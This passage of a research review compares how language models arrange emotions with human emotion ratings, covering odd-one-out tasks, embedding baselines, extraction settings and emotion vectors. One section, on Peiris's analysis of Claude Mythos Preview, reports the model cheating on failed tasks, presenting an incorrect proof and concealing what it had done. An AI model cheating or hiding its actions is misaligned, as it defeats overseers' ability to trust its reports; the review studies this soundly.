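| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

If the figure were about 0.75, valence would account for Gemini's entire match, but the two groups of people would still correlate at 0.68. The uncertainty is therefore much greater for the model than for people. Researchers could do this calculation on the larger set using Cowen and Keltner's existing valence ratings.

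The category matches suggest that Gemini's map shares more than valence with the human map. If the maps shared only a split into equal pleasant and unpleasant halves, each video would have half as many possible partners. The chance of matching the right category would then roughly double, from 18 to about 36 percent on the smaller set and from 16 to about 31 percent on the larger one. Gemini's rates were 50.5 and 54.6 percent. This is only rough evidence, because a finely graded valence scale would sort the videos better than a two-way split. Molmo's rate of 20.3 percent is lower than a two-way split would produce.

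### Choosing the odd one out

Rating scales limit people and models to emotions the researchers chose. An odd-one-out task avoids this by presenting three items and asking which differs most from the other two. In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 7.1 million such choices from Qwen2-VL 7B, which was given Cowen and Keltner's videos, and 5.5 million from Llama 3.1 70B, which was given captions instead. An algorithm then gave each video a position in a 30-dimensional space that reproduced the choices as well as possible.

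Collecting millions of choices from people was impractical, so Du and colleagues simulated the choices. For each set of three videos, they found the two with the most similar human ratings and treated the third as the odd one out. The human data therefore still depend on the rating scales that the task was meant to avoid.

Many of the dimensions in Qwen's space matched a single emotion. The clearest matches were with craving (a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings) and the appreciation of beauty (0.67). Llama's strongest dimension combined low control with low valence, and its correlation with each was about 0.77 in absolute value. Du and colleagues conclude that categories organise both spaces more than broad axes do.

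The algorithm may bias the results toward that conclusion. It allows no negative values, so it can't represent valence as one axis from unpleasant to pleasant and tends to split it into two dimensions. When Du and colleagues applied it to human ratings on 14 broad scales, they got one dimension for high valence (0.84) and another for low valence (−0.83).

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 open-weight models with people. They asked each model 35,000 times which of two words was more similar to a third, first for 128 objects and then for 213 emotion words from Shaver's study. Instruction-tuned models matched people more closely than base models did on both sets. For the objects, the best model accounted for 49 percent of the variance in the human map. For the emotions, Studdiford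 and colleagues chart which model properties go with a better match but do not list each model's score.

### Comparison with the brain

Du and colleagues also compared their maps with brain scans of five people watching the same videos. They measured the activity pattern in a small region around each point in the brain, used those patterns to build a table of similarities between videos, and correlated it with the tables from the models and from human ratings. Qwen's table matched the brain data better than Llama's or the human ratings did, scoring up to 160 percent as high as the ratings. Combining the category ratings with the broad scales did not raise the human ratings to Qwen's score.

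The researchers' explanation is that rating scales distort people's reports of emotion and that visual experience brings a model closer to the brain. But much of the match may come from what the videos show. Qwen saw the same images as the people in the scanner and was told to describe each video's content before choosing. Two beach scenes could produce similar brain activity and similar descriptions because both show a beach, whatever emotions they evoke. Qwen's advantage was clear in high-level visual areas, as expected if visual content explains the match, but it also appeared in regions associated with understanding other people. Repeating the comparison with an ordinary image-recognition model would show how much visual content contributes.

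The contrast with Llama is hard to interpret because the two models differ in size, developer and training, as well as in whether they take visual input. A short caption also leaves out much of what happens in a video.

### Hidden states and stated answers

*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* examined the internal representations of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, using 26 of Cowen and Keltner's 27 emotions. For each emotion, the researchers started with words that people had linked to its name in a free-association study, on average about 290 words in English and 241 in Chinese. They kept up to ten of these words, choosing those whose sparse-autoencoder features were most similar to those of the emotion's name. The features active on the chosen words, pooled across all 26 emotions, formed the model's emotion space. In the main analysis of Gemma, this space contained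 8,249 of the 16,384 features for English and 7,947 for Chinese.

The researchers call the result "structurally congruent with human perception", but they tested it against ratings of valence and arousal, not judgments of which emotions are alike. They had ratings for 7,178 of the English words and 3,319 of the Chinese words, and they show the sizes of the correlations only in a chart. They also used the emotion labels to train their three-dimensional map, so its clusters are partly a product of the training. The choice of words adds some human structure too. If people link *worry* to both fear and anxiety, the same word can help define both emotions in the model.

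For their second test, they trained a program to predict the valence and arousal ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words directly from the features, without using the map. Features in both the English and Chinese emotion spaces predicted the ratings about as well as the full set did, and better than features outside both spaces. This shows that the features carry information about valence and arousal, but it doesn't show whether the model places shame nearer to guilt or to fear.

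A direct test would correlate the cosine similarity between each pair of emotion vectors with how often people sort the two corresponding words together. Researchers could run it on Hollowell's Gemma vectors for every word that is also on Shaver's list.

Many researchers instead ask the model to judge similarity, which also works for models whose hidden states are not public. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* prompts a chatbot to rate how similar two concepts are. Another reason to ask the model, according to Studdiford and colleagues, is that there is no agreed method for finding the layers or components that hold comparable knowledge in different models.

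A model's stated answers can differ from its hidden states. In Studdiford and colleagues' object task, instruction tuning raised the match between Gemma 2 9B's answers and people's from 18 to 44 percent of the variance, while in Hollowell's study it barely changed the hidden-state similarities between emotions. Objects and emotions may behave differently, but the most likely explanation is that base models are bad at answering the question. A poor match in stated answers is therefore weak evidence that a model's internal arrangement is wrong.

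Wording matters too. Qwen tended to choose the last of the three videos until Du and colleagues rearranged the prompt.

### Emotions that models place differently

Some of the clearest differences concern social situations. In one of Cowen and Keltner's videos, a player offers a teammate a high five and the teammate ignores it. Viewers mostly reported awkwardness, but Gemini predicted interest and admiration. In another, someone on a sledge narrowly misses a car. Viewers felt relief, but Gemini's strongest prediction was amusement. These errors may come from misinterpreting the scenes rather than from an inaccurate representation of relief or awkwardness.

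Llama's captions led it to combine romance and sexual desire in one dimension, while Qwen also had a separate dimension for each. Du and colleagues report that Llama lacked the "erotic" and "achievement" clusters found in Qwen and in the human category ratings. Llama did have a dimension for triumph (0.38), but not a group of related achievement dimensions.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) found that models separate emotions more sharply than people do. GPT-4o drafted most of the everyday scenarios used in the study, and people then checked and edited them, leaving 270 that covered 15 emotions. Eight models judged every scenario on 17 appraisals, such as fairness, effort and control, while 41 people each judged a random sample of up to 30. The researchers used these judgments to represent each scenario as a point, so that each emotion formed a cluster. The overall layout was similar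 for models and people, but every model's clusters were tighter and farther apart. A classifier that used the judgments to tell two emotions apart was right 76 percent of the time for people and 94 to 97 percent for models.

Noise could explain part of this, because each human point averages fewer than four ratings and the reliability of those averages was only 0.44. Random noise would spread out the human clouds, but it should not bring their centres closer together, and the researchers report that the difference remained when they checked for sampling noise. The average profile of each emotion was also much more reliable than the individual points, with a correlation of 0.911 between random halves of the participants.

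Correlation-based RSA could miss this difference completely. If every distance between emotions in the model were twice the human distance, the two tables of distances would still correlate perfectly.

### Differences between languages

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, a program trained on English words predicted Chinese ratings less well than one trained on Chinese words, and vice versa. The models may represent emotion somewhat differently in the two languages, or English and Chinese speakers may rate some words differently. The correlation between the two groups' ratings of the same words would show how large a drop to expect from this second cause alone.

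Gemini scored nearly the same on Japanese viewers' ratings (0.558) as on Cowen and Keltner's American ones (0.555), but the videos and emotion lists also differed, so the comparison doesn't show whether language matters. *Too Categorical to be Human* varied culture more directly by telling models to answer as people of different nationalities. This hardly changed how sharply the models separated emotions, but the human participants all lived in the United States, so the study can't show whether people elsewhere separate emotions more or less sharply.

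## How much of the geometry comes from word use alone?

A model could arrange emotions much as people do based only on which words go with which emotions, without inferring what the characters in a story feel. Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, and stories about fear tend to share words such as *scream* and *shadow*. In Gemma 2, averaging the vectors of the individual words, without running any layers, reproduces much of the arrangement, but the valence axis is weaker and the second component has almost no match with arousal.

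Word use can make emotion words seem more or less similar than they are. *Love* and *hate* are opposites, but people write "I love this song" and "I hate this song", so a model that learns from contexts may place the two words too close together. Counting which words occur together can make synonyms seem too different, because a writer who has just called someone gloomy seldom adds that they are melancholy. Hollowell found something similar when comparing how Gemma's emotion vectors activate across 723 documents. Near-synonyms for calm, unpleasant states had vectors that pointed in similar directions, but they tended to occur one at a time, so their joint activity understated how similar they were.

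The love–hate problem is smaller for whole stories, since a loving scene and a hateful one use mostly different words. Word use alone could therefore produce a sensible map of emotions, which makes the objection serious.

### Averaging word vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues had expected a simple embedding model to show a similar structure. Hollowell tested this in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using the same 205,200 stories as before. Hollowell looked up each token's fixed vector in the embedding table, without running the model, and averaged the vectors from the 50th token onward. The later steps were the same, including the cleaning, which used the embeddings of the neutral dialogues. This average ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average.

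| Measure | Embedding table | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 and human valence | 0.479 | 0.720 |
| PC2 and human arousal | 0.179 | 0.668 |
| Variance on PC1 and PC2 | 23.1% and 14.5% | 26.7% and 13.4% |
| Match with layer 31's table of similarities | 0.882 | 1 |
| Cosine of *afraid* and *scared* | 0.960 | 0.987 |
| Cosine of *joyful* and *happy* | 0.916 | 0.977 |
| Cosine of *compassionate* and *empathetic* | 0.954 | 0.965 |

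A match of 0.882 means that the word averages account for about 78 percent of the variation in the final similarities between emotions. The first 22 layers barely improve on this, with an average match of about 0.89. The ten k-means groups from the embedding table also resemble Gemma's published groups, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.481. Rerunning k-means on layer 31 itself gives an average of only 0.622 against the same published groups.

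Valence accounts for 23 percent of the variation in PC1 among the rated emotions in the embedding table (a correlation of 0.479), compared with 52 percent at layer 31. The layers therefore strengthen the valence axis considerably, even though most pairs of emotions keep roughly the same similarity.

I think Hollowell goes too far in concluding that the network has to build its representation of arousal itself. The 0.179 correlation is for PC2 alone, and in the first half of the network PC1 or PC3 usually matches arousal better than PC2 does. Other static word vectors predicted human arousal ratings at 0.48 or better when researchers trained a predictor on rated words. Gemma's embedding table may contain similar information without any one leading component capturing it, in which case the layers partly make existing information more prominent. Measuring how well the table's first few components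 together predict arousal would help settle this.

### The same test in six models

Hollowell later repeated the test in all six Gemma 2 models. The table gives the correlations with human ratings before and after the cleaning step, all computed from the models' embedding tables.

| Model | Valence, uncleaned | Valence, cleaned | Arousal, uncleaned | Arousal, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, base | 0.030 | 0.485 | 0.195 | 0.125 |
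| 2B, tuned | 0.029 | 0.485 | 0.193 | 0.128 |
| 9B, base | 0.063 | 0.507 | 0.315 | 0.150 |
| 9B, tuned | 0.074 | 0.500 | 0.325 | 0.174 |
| 27B, base | 0.378 | 0.479 | 0.282 | 0.179 |
| 27B, tuned | 0.380 | 0.479 | 0.288 | 0.178 |

After cleaning, the table's correlation with human ratings is moderate for valence in every model and too weak to distinguish from chance for arousal. By the analysis layer, about two thirds of the way through each model, the correlation has risen by 0.21 to 0.29 for valence and by 0.24 to 0.49 for arousal. The table shows the same contrast with other human norms. Across three sets, its correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.54 for valence and from 0.00 to 0.22 for arousal.

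The embedding table already contains information about valence, but in the four smaller models, the main axis before cleaning has almost nothing to do with it. Hollowell suspects that this axis reflects general properties of the text, such as word frequency or formatting. Valence becomes the main axis only after the cleaning removes the three directions that vary most in neutral dialogue.

### Identifying emotions from word counts

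Another of Hollowell's tests shows how much vocabulary alone can do. Hollowell fitted a single rotation and rescaling between two Gemma models, and it predicted where emotions left out of the fitting would lie in the second model. To check whether this depended on using the same stories for both models, Hollowell built one model's vectors from 50 topics and the other's from the remaining 50. For 87 to 92 percent of emotions, the predicted vector was closest to the correct emotion out of 171.

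Plain word counts, without a language model, did about as well. Matching each emotion's counts from one half of the topics to those from the other half gave the correct emotion 88 percent of the time. Removing the emotion names made no difference. Success at this task is therefore weak evidence that two models share any understanding of emotion beyond which words go with each emotion.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic's ban on naming the emotion in the stories. Averages of static word vectors were enough to identify emotions, even on new topics and with the emotion word banned. The static vectors for the emotion words alone reproduced most of this result. Directions built from whole stories improved AUC by only 0.04 to 0.13.

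The ban only partly controls for word use, because the vector for *nervous* probably resembles the vectors for the words that remain in the story, such as those describing the damp palms and bouncing leg. We need texts whose remaining words are less closely associated with the emotion.

### Texts without emotion words

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 short prompts that evoke an emotion without naming it. In one, a dog has died after fourteen years; in another, someone is breaking into a flat while the user's phone runs out of battery. The vector for the intended emotion was generally strongly active just before Claude replied. But some prompts still contain obvious clues. The one for anger ends with "I want to scream", and the one for guilt with "I feel terrible".

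Hollowell could not straightforwardly reproduce this in Gemma. The intended emotion did not have the highest raw score on any of the 12 prompts. It ranked in the top 15 on all 12 after Hollowell subtracted each vector's average score, but Hollowell added that correction after seeing the first test fail and does not count the result as a finding. Hollowell also took the scores from the user's last token, where the match is weaker in Claude too.

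In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tried to remove the emotional vocabulary more thoroughly. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 vignettes covering eight emotions, without emotion words, sentiment phrases or descriptions of what anyone felt. One for grief describes a table set for two, with an untouched plate, cold coffee, a man's photograph and a small urn. Keeman compared these vignettes with 80 crowdsourced texts that contained emotion words, using base and instruction-tuned versions of three models.

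Probes trained on the hidden states separated the vignettes from neutral texts almost perfectly in all six models, and did so within the first 9 to 38 percent of the layers. They were detecting more than vivid writing. Keeman also tested 24 neutral texts with similar length and sensory detail, and the probe gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the vignettes.

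Telling the eight emotions apart was slightly harder without emotion words. The first two columns of figures below give AUC for that task. The last two give silhouette scores for grouping the texts by emotion and by source, where a score near 0 means the groups overlap heavily.

| Model | With emotion words | Without emotion words | Grouping by emotion | Grouping by source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
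| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.042 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, tuned | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.040 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.044 | 0.117 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.089 | 0.072 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.038 | 0.133 |

Keeman concludes that models detect emotional content with one mechanism and identify the particular emotion with another. The scores alone don't establish this. Choosing among eight emotions is harder than separating emotional from neutral text, so one representation could produce both results.

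The results rule out a simple reliance on emotion words, but they don't answer the broader objection about vocabulary. Keeman checked the vignettes against lists of roughly 20 to 25 words per emotion. Such a list would be unlikely to include *urn*, which is a strong clue to grief. A classifier trained on averages of static word vectors would be a much stronger baseline than a keyword list.

The silhouette scores matter most for the geometry. In four of the six models, the texts group more by source than by emotion, so a sad vignette may lie closer to an angry vignette than to a sad crowdsourced text. Keeman attributes this to the presence or absence of emotion words, but the two sources also differ in author and style. All the scores are low, and Keeman treats this part of the study as exploratory because it has only four vignettes for each combination of emotion and topic. Despite the grouping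 by source, probes trained on one source worked fairly well on the other, with AUCs of 0.81 to 0.96, so the two kinds of text must share some emotional information.

### Changing the meaning but hardly any words

Nearly identical prompts provide better evidence against the vocabulary explanation. In one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, a user reports taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The two versions differ by only one digit in the dose, which is either 1,000 mg, a safe amount, or 8,000 mg, which can be fatal. The rest of the wording suggests happiness ("I feel really great right now").

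In Claude's early layers, the two prompts produced no clear difference in the *terrified* vector. In later layers, the vector was more active for the dangerous dose, especially just before Claude's reply. A simple average of word vectors would be unlikely to produce this result, because the numbers 1 and 8 have no fixed emotional meaning. Claude has to combine the number with the drug and what it has learned about overdoses.

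Negation gives a similar result. When a user says they are not feeling an emotion, the emotion word activates the matching vector in the early layers in much the same way as when they say they are feeling it. By the late layers, the activation is still strong for the affirmative statement but has fallen almost to zero for the negated one. If the representation were only an average of the words, the two statements would differ only by the contribution of *not*, which would be the same for every emotion.

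The anniversary-party test described earlier controls for wording in another way. Static embeddings would be the same for every token in the shared description of the party, so they could not produce the difference found there in Claude's late layers.

These tests show that when an emotion vector becomes active in Claude depends on context, but not that context determines how the vectors are arranged. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and averaging removes much of what is specific to each story while keeping the vocabulary that recurs across them. A model could therefore infer that an overdose is frightening even if the arrangement of its 171 emotion vectors comes mostly from word use.

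### Where the vectors peak

An emotion vector's strongest activation often falls on a token that is not an emotional word. In the document search described earlier, Hollowell found that for 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6 percent), the strongest token was a number, a punctuation mark or symbol, whitespace, or a function word such as *the*. Across the top 20 passages for every vector, the rate was 48.4 percent.

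Random directions land on such tokens 66.0 percent of the time. For this comparison, Hollowell gives the emotion vectors a rate of 51.5 percent rather than 52.6 percent, which is 14.5 percentage points lower than the rate for random directions. The reliability of that gap depends on how many of the vectors are independent. The top-20 lists for sixteen fear-related emotion vectors had 320 places in total, but contained only 72 different peaks.

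Some of the peaks have no obvious connection with emotion. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top documents for both *desperate* and *surprised*, and both vectors often peaked on contractions such as *didn't*. When one of an emotion's top documents contained the word for that emotion, the peak fell on that word in only 9 of 148 cases (6.1 percent). This is evidence against simple word-spotting, but it isn't very surprising, since the stories used to build the vectors avoided those words.

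A peak on a comma could be a chance extreme value, or the model could be storing a summary of the preceding phrase there, as Tigges and colleagues found for sentiment. The wider passages usually fit the emotion better than the peak tokens did, so Hollowell considers the vectors reliable for finding emotional passages but not for locating the emotion within them.

### Emotions or situations?

The result of the overdose test may have another explanation, which is that the *terrified* vector represents danger, which often occurs with terror in text, rather than terror itself. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues more generally that a model might represent features of situations, such as how few options remain or whether anyone is watching. Because people describe situations in emotional language, researchers looking for 171 emotions would then find the parts of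 this representation that correlate with those emotions. The extraction method would give similar vectors whether the model represented emotions or situations.

Peiris relied on Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and ran no new experiments. In some failed tasks, the activation of the *desperate* vector rose while the model had no way to succeed and fell when it found one, even if that meant cheating. The drop could reflect desperation easing, or only the change from having no options to having one.

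In one case, the *hopeful* and *satisfied* vectors rose as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers this anomalous if the vectors represent emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. I don't find this convincing, because satisfaction depends on what people believe they have achieved, and they are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong.

The two explanations also overlap more than Peiris allows. For appraisal theorists, judging that a great deal is at stake and few options remain is part of what makes a state desperation. A model that represented such judgements would therefore represent much of the emotion concept as these theorists understand it. The explanations' predictions differ when two people in the same situation feel different emotions. Anthropic's design approximates this case by pairing every topic with all 171 emotions, but Claude could still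 add a threat to the frightened version of a story about a fence and an insult to the angry one.

Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors during episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic had analysed these episodes using other internal features, including ones for concealment and avoiding suspicion. If those features were active while the emotion vectors did not change, the 171 emotion directions would not capture something important about the model's behaviour. But this would not show that the emotion vectors represent situations instead of emotions.

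### Controls that are still missing

The embedding-table baseline removes both word order and all the layers. Scrambling the words of each story and then running the full model would separate their effects. If the arrangement at layer 31 survived the scrambling, the layers would be refining information about vocabulary. If the valence and arousal axes weakened sharply, they would depend on how the words combine. However, scrambled text is so unusual that some weakening might have nothing to do with emotion.

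We also don't know whether the later valence axis is the embedding table's axis carried forward or a new one that matches the same ratings. Hollowell suggests measuring the angle between them and the share of the later variance that lies along the earlier axis. Researchers can calculate both from public vectors. To show that the later axis depends on the earlier one, they would also have to alter the hidden states along the earlier axis and see what changes in later layers.

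The baseline needs repeating in other model families too. Hollowell suggests Kimi, a Chinese model with a different tokenizer, as the next test.

The most useful control would be to build emotion vectors from many sets of texts like the Tylenol prompts, in which a small change of wording alters the emotion, and compare their arrangement with that of vectors built from ordinary stories. Such texts would be difficult to write for all 171 emotions, but 20 or 30 emotions would be enough to test whether valence and arousal are still the main dimensions when the vocabulary is nearly constant.

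## How much depends on the texts, the emotion list and the analysis?

The valence axis is fairly robust to changes in the texts, but the arousal axis is not. The clearest evidence comes from *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, in which van der Ben and colleagues had two models write stories and then ran each model on both sets of stories.

### Two models, two sets of stories

The models were Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, and Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. Each wrote nine short stories for each of Anthropic's 171 emotions. The researchers computed emotion vectors at nearly every layer, then correlated PC1 with Mohammad's valence ratings and PC2 with his arousal ratings. The table shows the correlation at the best layer and the valence correlation two thirds of the way through each model, where the Claude and Gemma 2 studies took their vectors.

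| Model | Stories by | Best valence | Best arousal | Valence at two-thirds depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.10 |

In the swap, Apertus's PC2 matched arousal twice as well on Gemma's stories as on its own, so a model can represent arousal well in text it didn't write. The swap also shows that both models have some information about arousal.

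We still don't know what makes Gemma's stories better for this purpose. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that the stories vary more in intensity and in bodily signs of arousal, but left that analysis to later work. The stories also differ in length, averaging about 215 words for Apertus and 144 for Gemma.

Chance could explain part of the difference, because there were only nine stories per emotion. With 1,200 stories per emotion, Hollowell found that resampling the stories moved the valence correlation by only about 0.003 and the arousal correlation by 0.009 to 0.023. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of stories, so it should be about 11.5 times as large with nine stories (√(1,200/9)), or roughly 0.03 for valence and 0.1 to 0.3 for arousal. This estimate is crude because the models differ, but it means a gap of 0.2 between two collections could be partly due to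 chance. The agreement between the two models doesn't rule this out, because both were given the same stories. A second collection from each writer would be a good test.

The stories cover 100 topics, but each emotion has only nine stories, so the emotions can't all have the same topics. Anthropic's design balances topics across emotions, but here some of the difference between two emotion vectors could also come from their stories' topics, such as an eviction for one and a birthday party for the other.

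The valence correlation can depend heavily on the layer, as the last column of the table shows. On Gemma's stories, the correlation in Gemma 4 fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17 and did not recover in later layers. If the researchers had looked only at two-thirds depth, they would have found no valence axis in this model. Yet the overall arrangement of the emotions changed little between layers, so valence probably moved to another component when something else became the largest source of variation. Correlating valence with PC2 and PC3 as well would test this.

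### Model-written and human-written texts

Models wrote both collections, and Claude wrote the stories used in the Anthropic and Gemma 2 studies. Model-written fiction may express emotion in unusually clear and stereotyped ways, so researchers have also tested whether the results hold for human writing.

Reichman and colleagues compared their synthetic sentences with eight human-written datasets, including tweets, news headlines, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. For each emotion, they measured the cosine similarity between the average hidden states for the synthetic sentences and for the human texts. The average similarities for English and non-English datasets ranged from 0.83 to 0.94 across five models.

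Those cosines should be compared with the cosines for mismatched emotions, such as anger in tweets and joy in synthetic sentences. If mismatched pairs also had a cosine of 0.8, a matched cosine of 0.84 would mean little. The distances between texts also carried over less well in some models than in others, and about half the layers in the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 distorted them badly.

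The results were weaker for individual texts. Linear classifiers in the synthetic emotion space identified the emotion in human texts with an average accuracy of 39 to 47 percent. This may be well above chance, depending on how many labels each dataset has and how common the most frequent one is. The averages for an emotion can match closely even when many single texts are hard to classify.

*A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) found that emotion directions learned from one dataset worked on others with little loss of accuracy. The datasets contained tweets, dialogues, people's descriptions of events and model-written texts, with six emotions in each. The study derived each emotion's direction from up to 200 examples, then tested it on pairs of texts, one expressing that emotion and one expressing a different emotion. Accuracy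 was the share of pairs in which the text expressing the emotion lay further along the direction.

This is good evidence that the datasets share emotional information, but the task is fairly easy. A direction that captured only valence would separate happiness from most of the other five emotions. The test also provides little evidence on whether, for example, fear lies closer to disgust or to sadness in both kinds of text.

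In Maheswaran and Desarkar's study, a classifier using the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B identified the emotion in 95 percent of the model-written texts but only 54 percent of the tweets. Human-written dialogues were at least as easy to classify as the model-written texts, so authorship can't fully explain the difference. Tweets are also short, and their labels may be less reliable.

### Testing the vectors on ordinary documents

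Hollowell kept the emotion vectors from Claude's stories but measured their activation in documents from public datasets. For each pair of emotions, Hollowell correlated the two vectors' activations across 831,703 tokens. The table of these correlations matched the table of cosines between the vectors at 0.907. The match was still 0.895 after removing differences between documents, and 0.894 after excluding the tokens with the strongest activations.

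The tokens came from 723 documents, chosen from 47,274 because they contained some of the strongest activations for at least one emotion. The result may therefore not hold for typical text. A bigger problem is that much of the match follows from the mathematics. A vector's activation is its dot product with a hidden state, so the correlation between the activations of vectors a and b is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

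where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. If the hidden states varied equally in every direction, this would be exactly the cosine between a and b. Any 171 vectors would then give a perfect match, even vectors for vegetables.

Real hidden states do not vary equally in every direction, so a high match was not guaranteed, but the score of 0.907 still needs a baseline. Hollowell could get one by applying the same random rotation to all 171 vectors and repeating the test. The rotation would leave the cosines between the vectors unchanged but destroy their connection with emotion. If the rotated vectors also scored about 0.9, the original score would not be evidence of anything specific to emotion.

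None of these studies directly compares the full arrangement of emotion vectors from human-written stories with that from model-written stories. This would require extracting vectors for the same long list of emotions from each set of stories and correlating the two sets of pairwise similarities. Hollowell proposes a version of this experiment using either human writers or a second model.

### How the emotion list sets the axes

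The choice of words can decide which axis comes first. Suppose a model places four equally unpleasant emotions as follows:

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terror | −2 | 2 | −1 |
| Fury | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gloom | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Fatigue | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The variance is 0 for valence, 4 for arousal and 0.5 for dominance. PC1 is therefore arousal, with 89 percent of the variance, and PC2 is dominance, with 11 percent. Valence does not appear in either component, although the model represents it well.

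Adding delight at (2, 1, 0) and contentment at (2, −1, 0) changes the variances to 3.56, 3 and 0.33. Valence now ranks first with 52 percent of the variance, followed by arousal with 44 percent and dominance with 5 percent, even though the model and the positions of the first four emotions have not changed.

The list of 171 emotions counts many near-synonyms, such as *afraid*, *scared* and *frightened*, as separate emotions. Each group of near-synonyms pulls the components towards whatever distinguishes it from the other emotions. Hollowell found, using random subsets of 27 emotions, that shortening the list has a large effect on arousal. Merging the near-synonyms and repeating the analysis would show how much they affect the results.

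The list also explains the surplus of unpleasant emotions on PC1 in Gemma 2 27B. Hollowell compared the size of the surplus with the size that human ratings predict, and also used a regression to predict each emotion's position on PC1 from its valence rating. The median emotion was only 0.05 standard deviations closer to the pleasant end than predicted, and a significance test found no overall lean (p = 0.99).

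That significance test adds little, because the prediction errors in an ordinary regression always average zero. A model that shifted every emotion equally towards the unpleasant end would also pass. The comparison of counts is better evidence that the surplus comes from the list, but it can't detect a uniform shift either, because PCA sets the zero point at the average of the listed emotions.

### Extraction settings

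*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) used the same extraction method on 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model read short passages expressing 20 emotions or a neutral state. Jeong took the hidden state at the last token, subtracted the overall average and built a table of similarities for each model. Among the instruction-tuned models from five families, rank correlations between these tables ranged from 0.74 to 0.92.

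Changing the method within a single model had a much larger effect. Jeong compared vectors from passages a model read with vectors from stories it wrote, and also varied the settings for the written stories. The table shows the rank correlation between the two versions in each comparison.

| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading passages or writing stories | 0.09 | 0.36 |
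| Eight settings for the written stories | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The eight settings included the number of stories, their maximum length, the layer, the token position and whether Jeong subtracted a neutral average or the average over all emotions. On these figures, two studies could both extract emotion vectors from generated stories and get unrelated arrangements because they differed in settings that researchers often treat as minor details.

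Noise may explain much of this. One of the two configurations used a single prompt and a single story per emotion, so its similarities could change completely with a new set of stories. Jeong also describes the comparison inconsistently, giving one run's precision as 8-bit in the main text and 16-bit in a figure caption. Running each configuration twice, with new stories each time, would show how closely its own results match, which limits how closely they can match any others.

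Mistral's 8-bit stories matched the reading-based vectors at 0.41, but its 16-bit stories matched them at only 0.09. Lower precision should not improve the match, so the 16-bit stories may have been a poor sample.

The effect of precision is also mixed up with the effect of the texts, because a small rounding difference can make a model produce a different word and then a different story. When Hollowell kept the texts the same and compared 16-bit with 32-bit calculations in Gemma 2 27B, the two vectors for each emotion had a cosine of at least 0.9998. This suggests that rounding alone has little effect at 16 bits, but it doesn't test 8-bit numbers.

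The choice of software had almost no effect on the vectors. Jeong extracted the same vectors from Llama 3.2 3B with two widely used libraries, and the average cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.999998.

The instructions around a text can also affect the results. In Maheswaran and Desarkar's experiment with tweets, telling Llama 3.1 8B to identify the emotion raised the classifier's accuracy at the last layer from 54 to 79 percent. A longer instruction with the same purpose raised it only to 56 percent. The short instruction also moved the best results from the early layers to the later ones, which may explain why previous studies disagreed about where models represent emotion.

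### Crowded hidden states

In some models, the hidden states for unrelated texts point in nearly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Jeong measured it as the average cosine similarity between the hidden states for 20 neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." The average ranged from 0.49 in the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B to 0.997 in the base version of Gemma 3 1B. At 0.997, the part of a hidden state that distinguishes one sentence from another is about 5 percent as long as the part the sentences share.

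The similarities between emotions in that Gemma model correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with those in every other model, including its own instruction-tuned version. Jeong argues that such a low match is unreliable and shouldn't be taken as evidence that the model organises emotions differently. Rescaling the similarities can't fix this problem, because it doesn't change the correlations. Jeong recommends reporting anisotropy with every comparison and being suspicious of anisotropy values above 0.95.

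That threshold may be too simple. Jeong subtracts the average before comparing emotions, which should already remove most of the shared direction. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B is also far above the threshold, at 0.982, but it matched the five other families at 0.53 to 0.63. Numerical errors could be part of the base version's problem, because its calculations failed from about layer 12 onward. Hollowell had similar failures in Gemma 2 27B with the same 16-bit format and switched to one that can hold larger numbers, which Jeong also suggests for Gemma 3.

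### Old ratings, English words and chosen layers

Hollowell and Sofroniew and colleagues both used the 1977 ratings, which came from 300 respondents rating 151 emotion terms. Replacing the 45 shared emotions with the 161 in Mohammad's lexicon would roughly halve the statistical uncertainty of a correlation, though Mohammad's raters answered a different kind of question.

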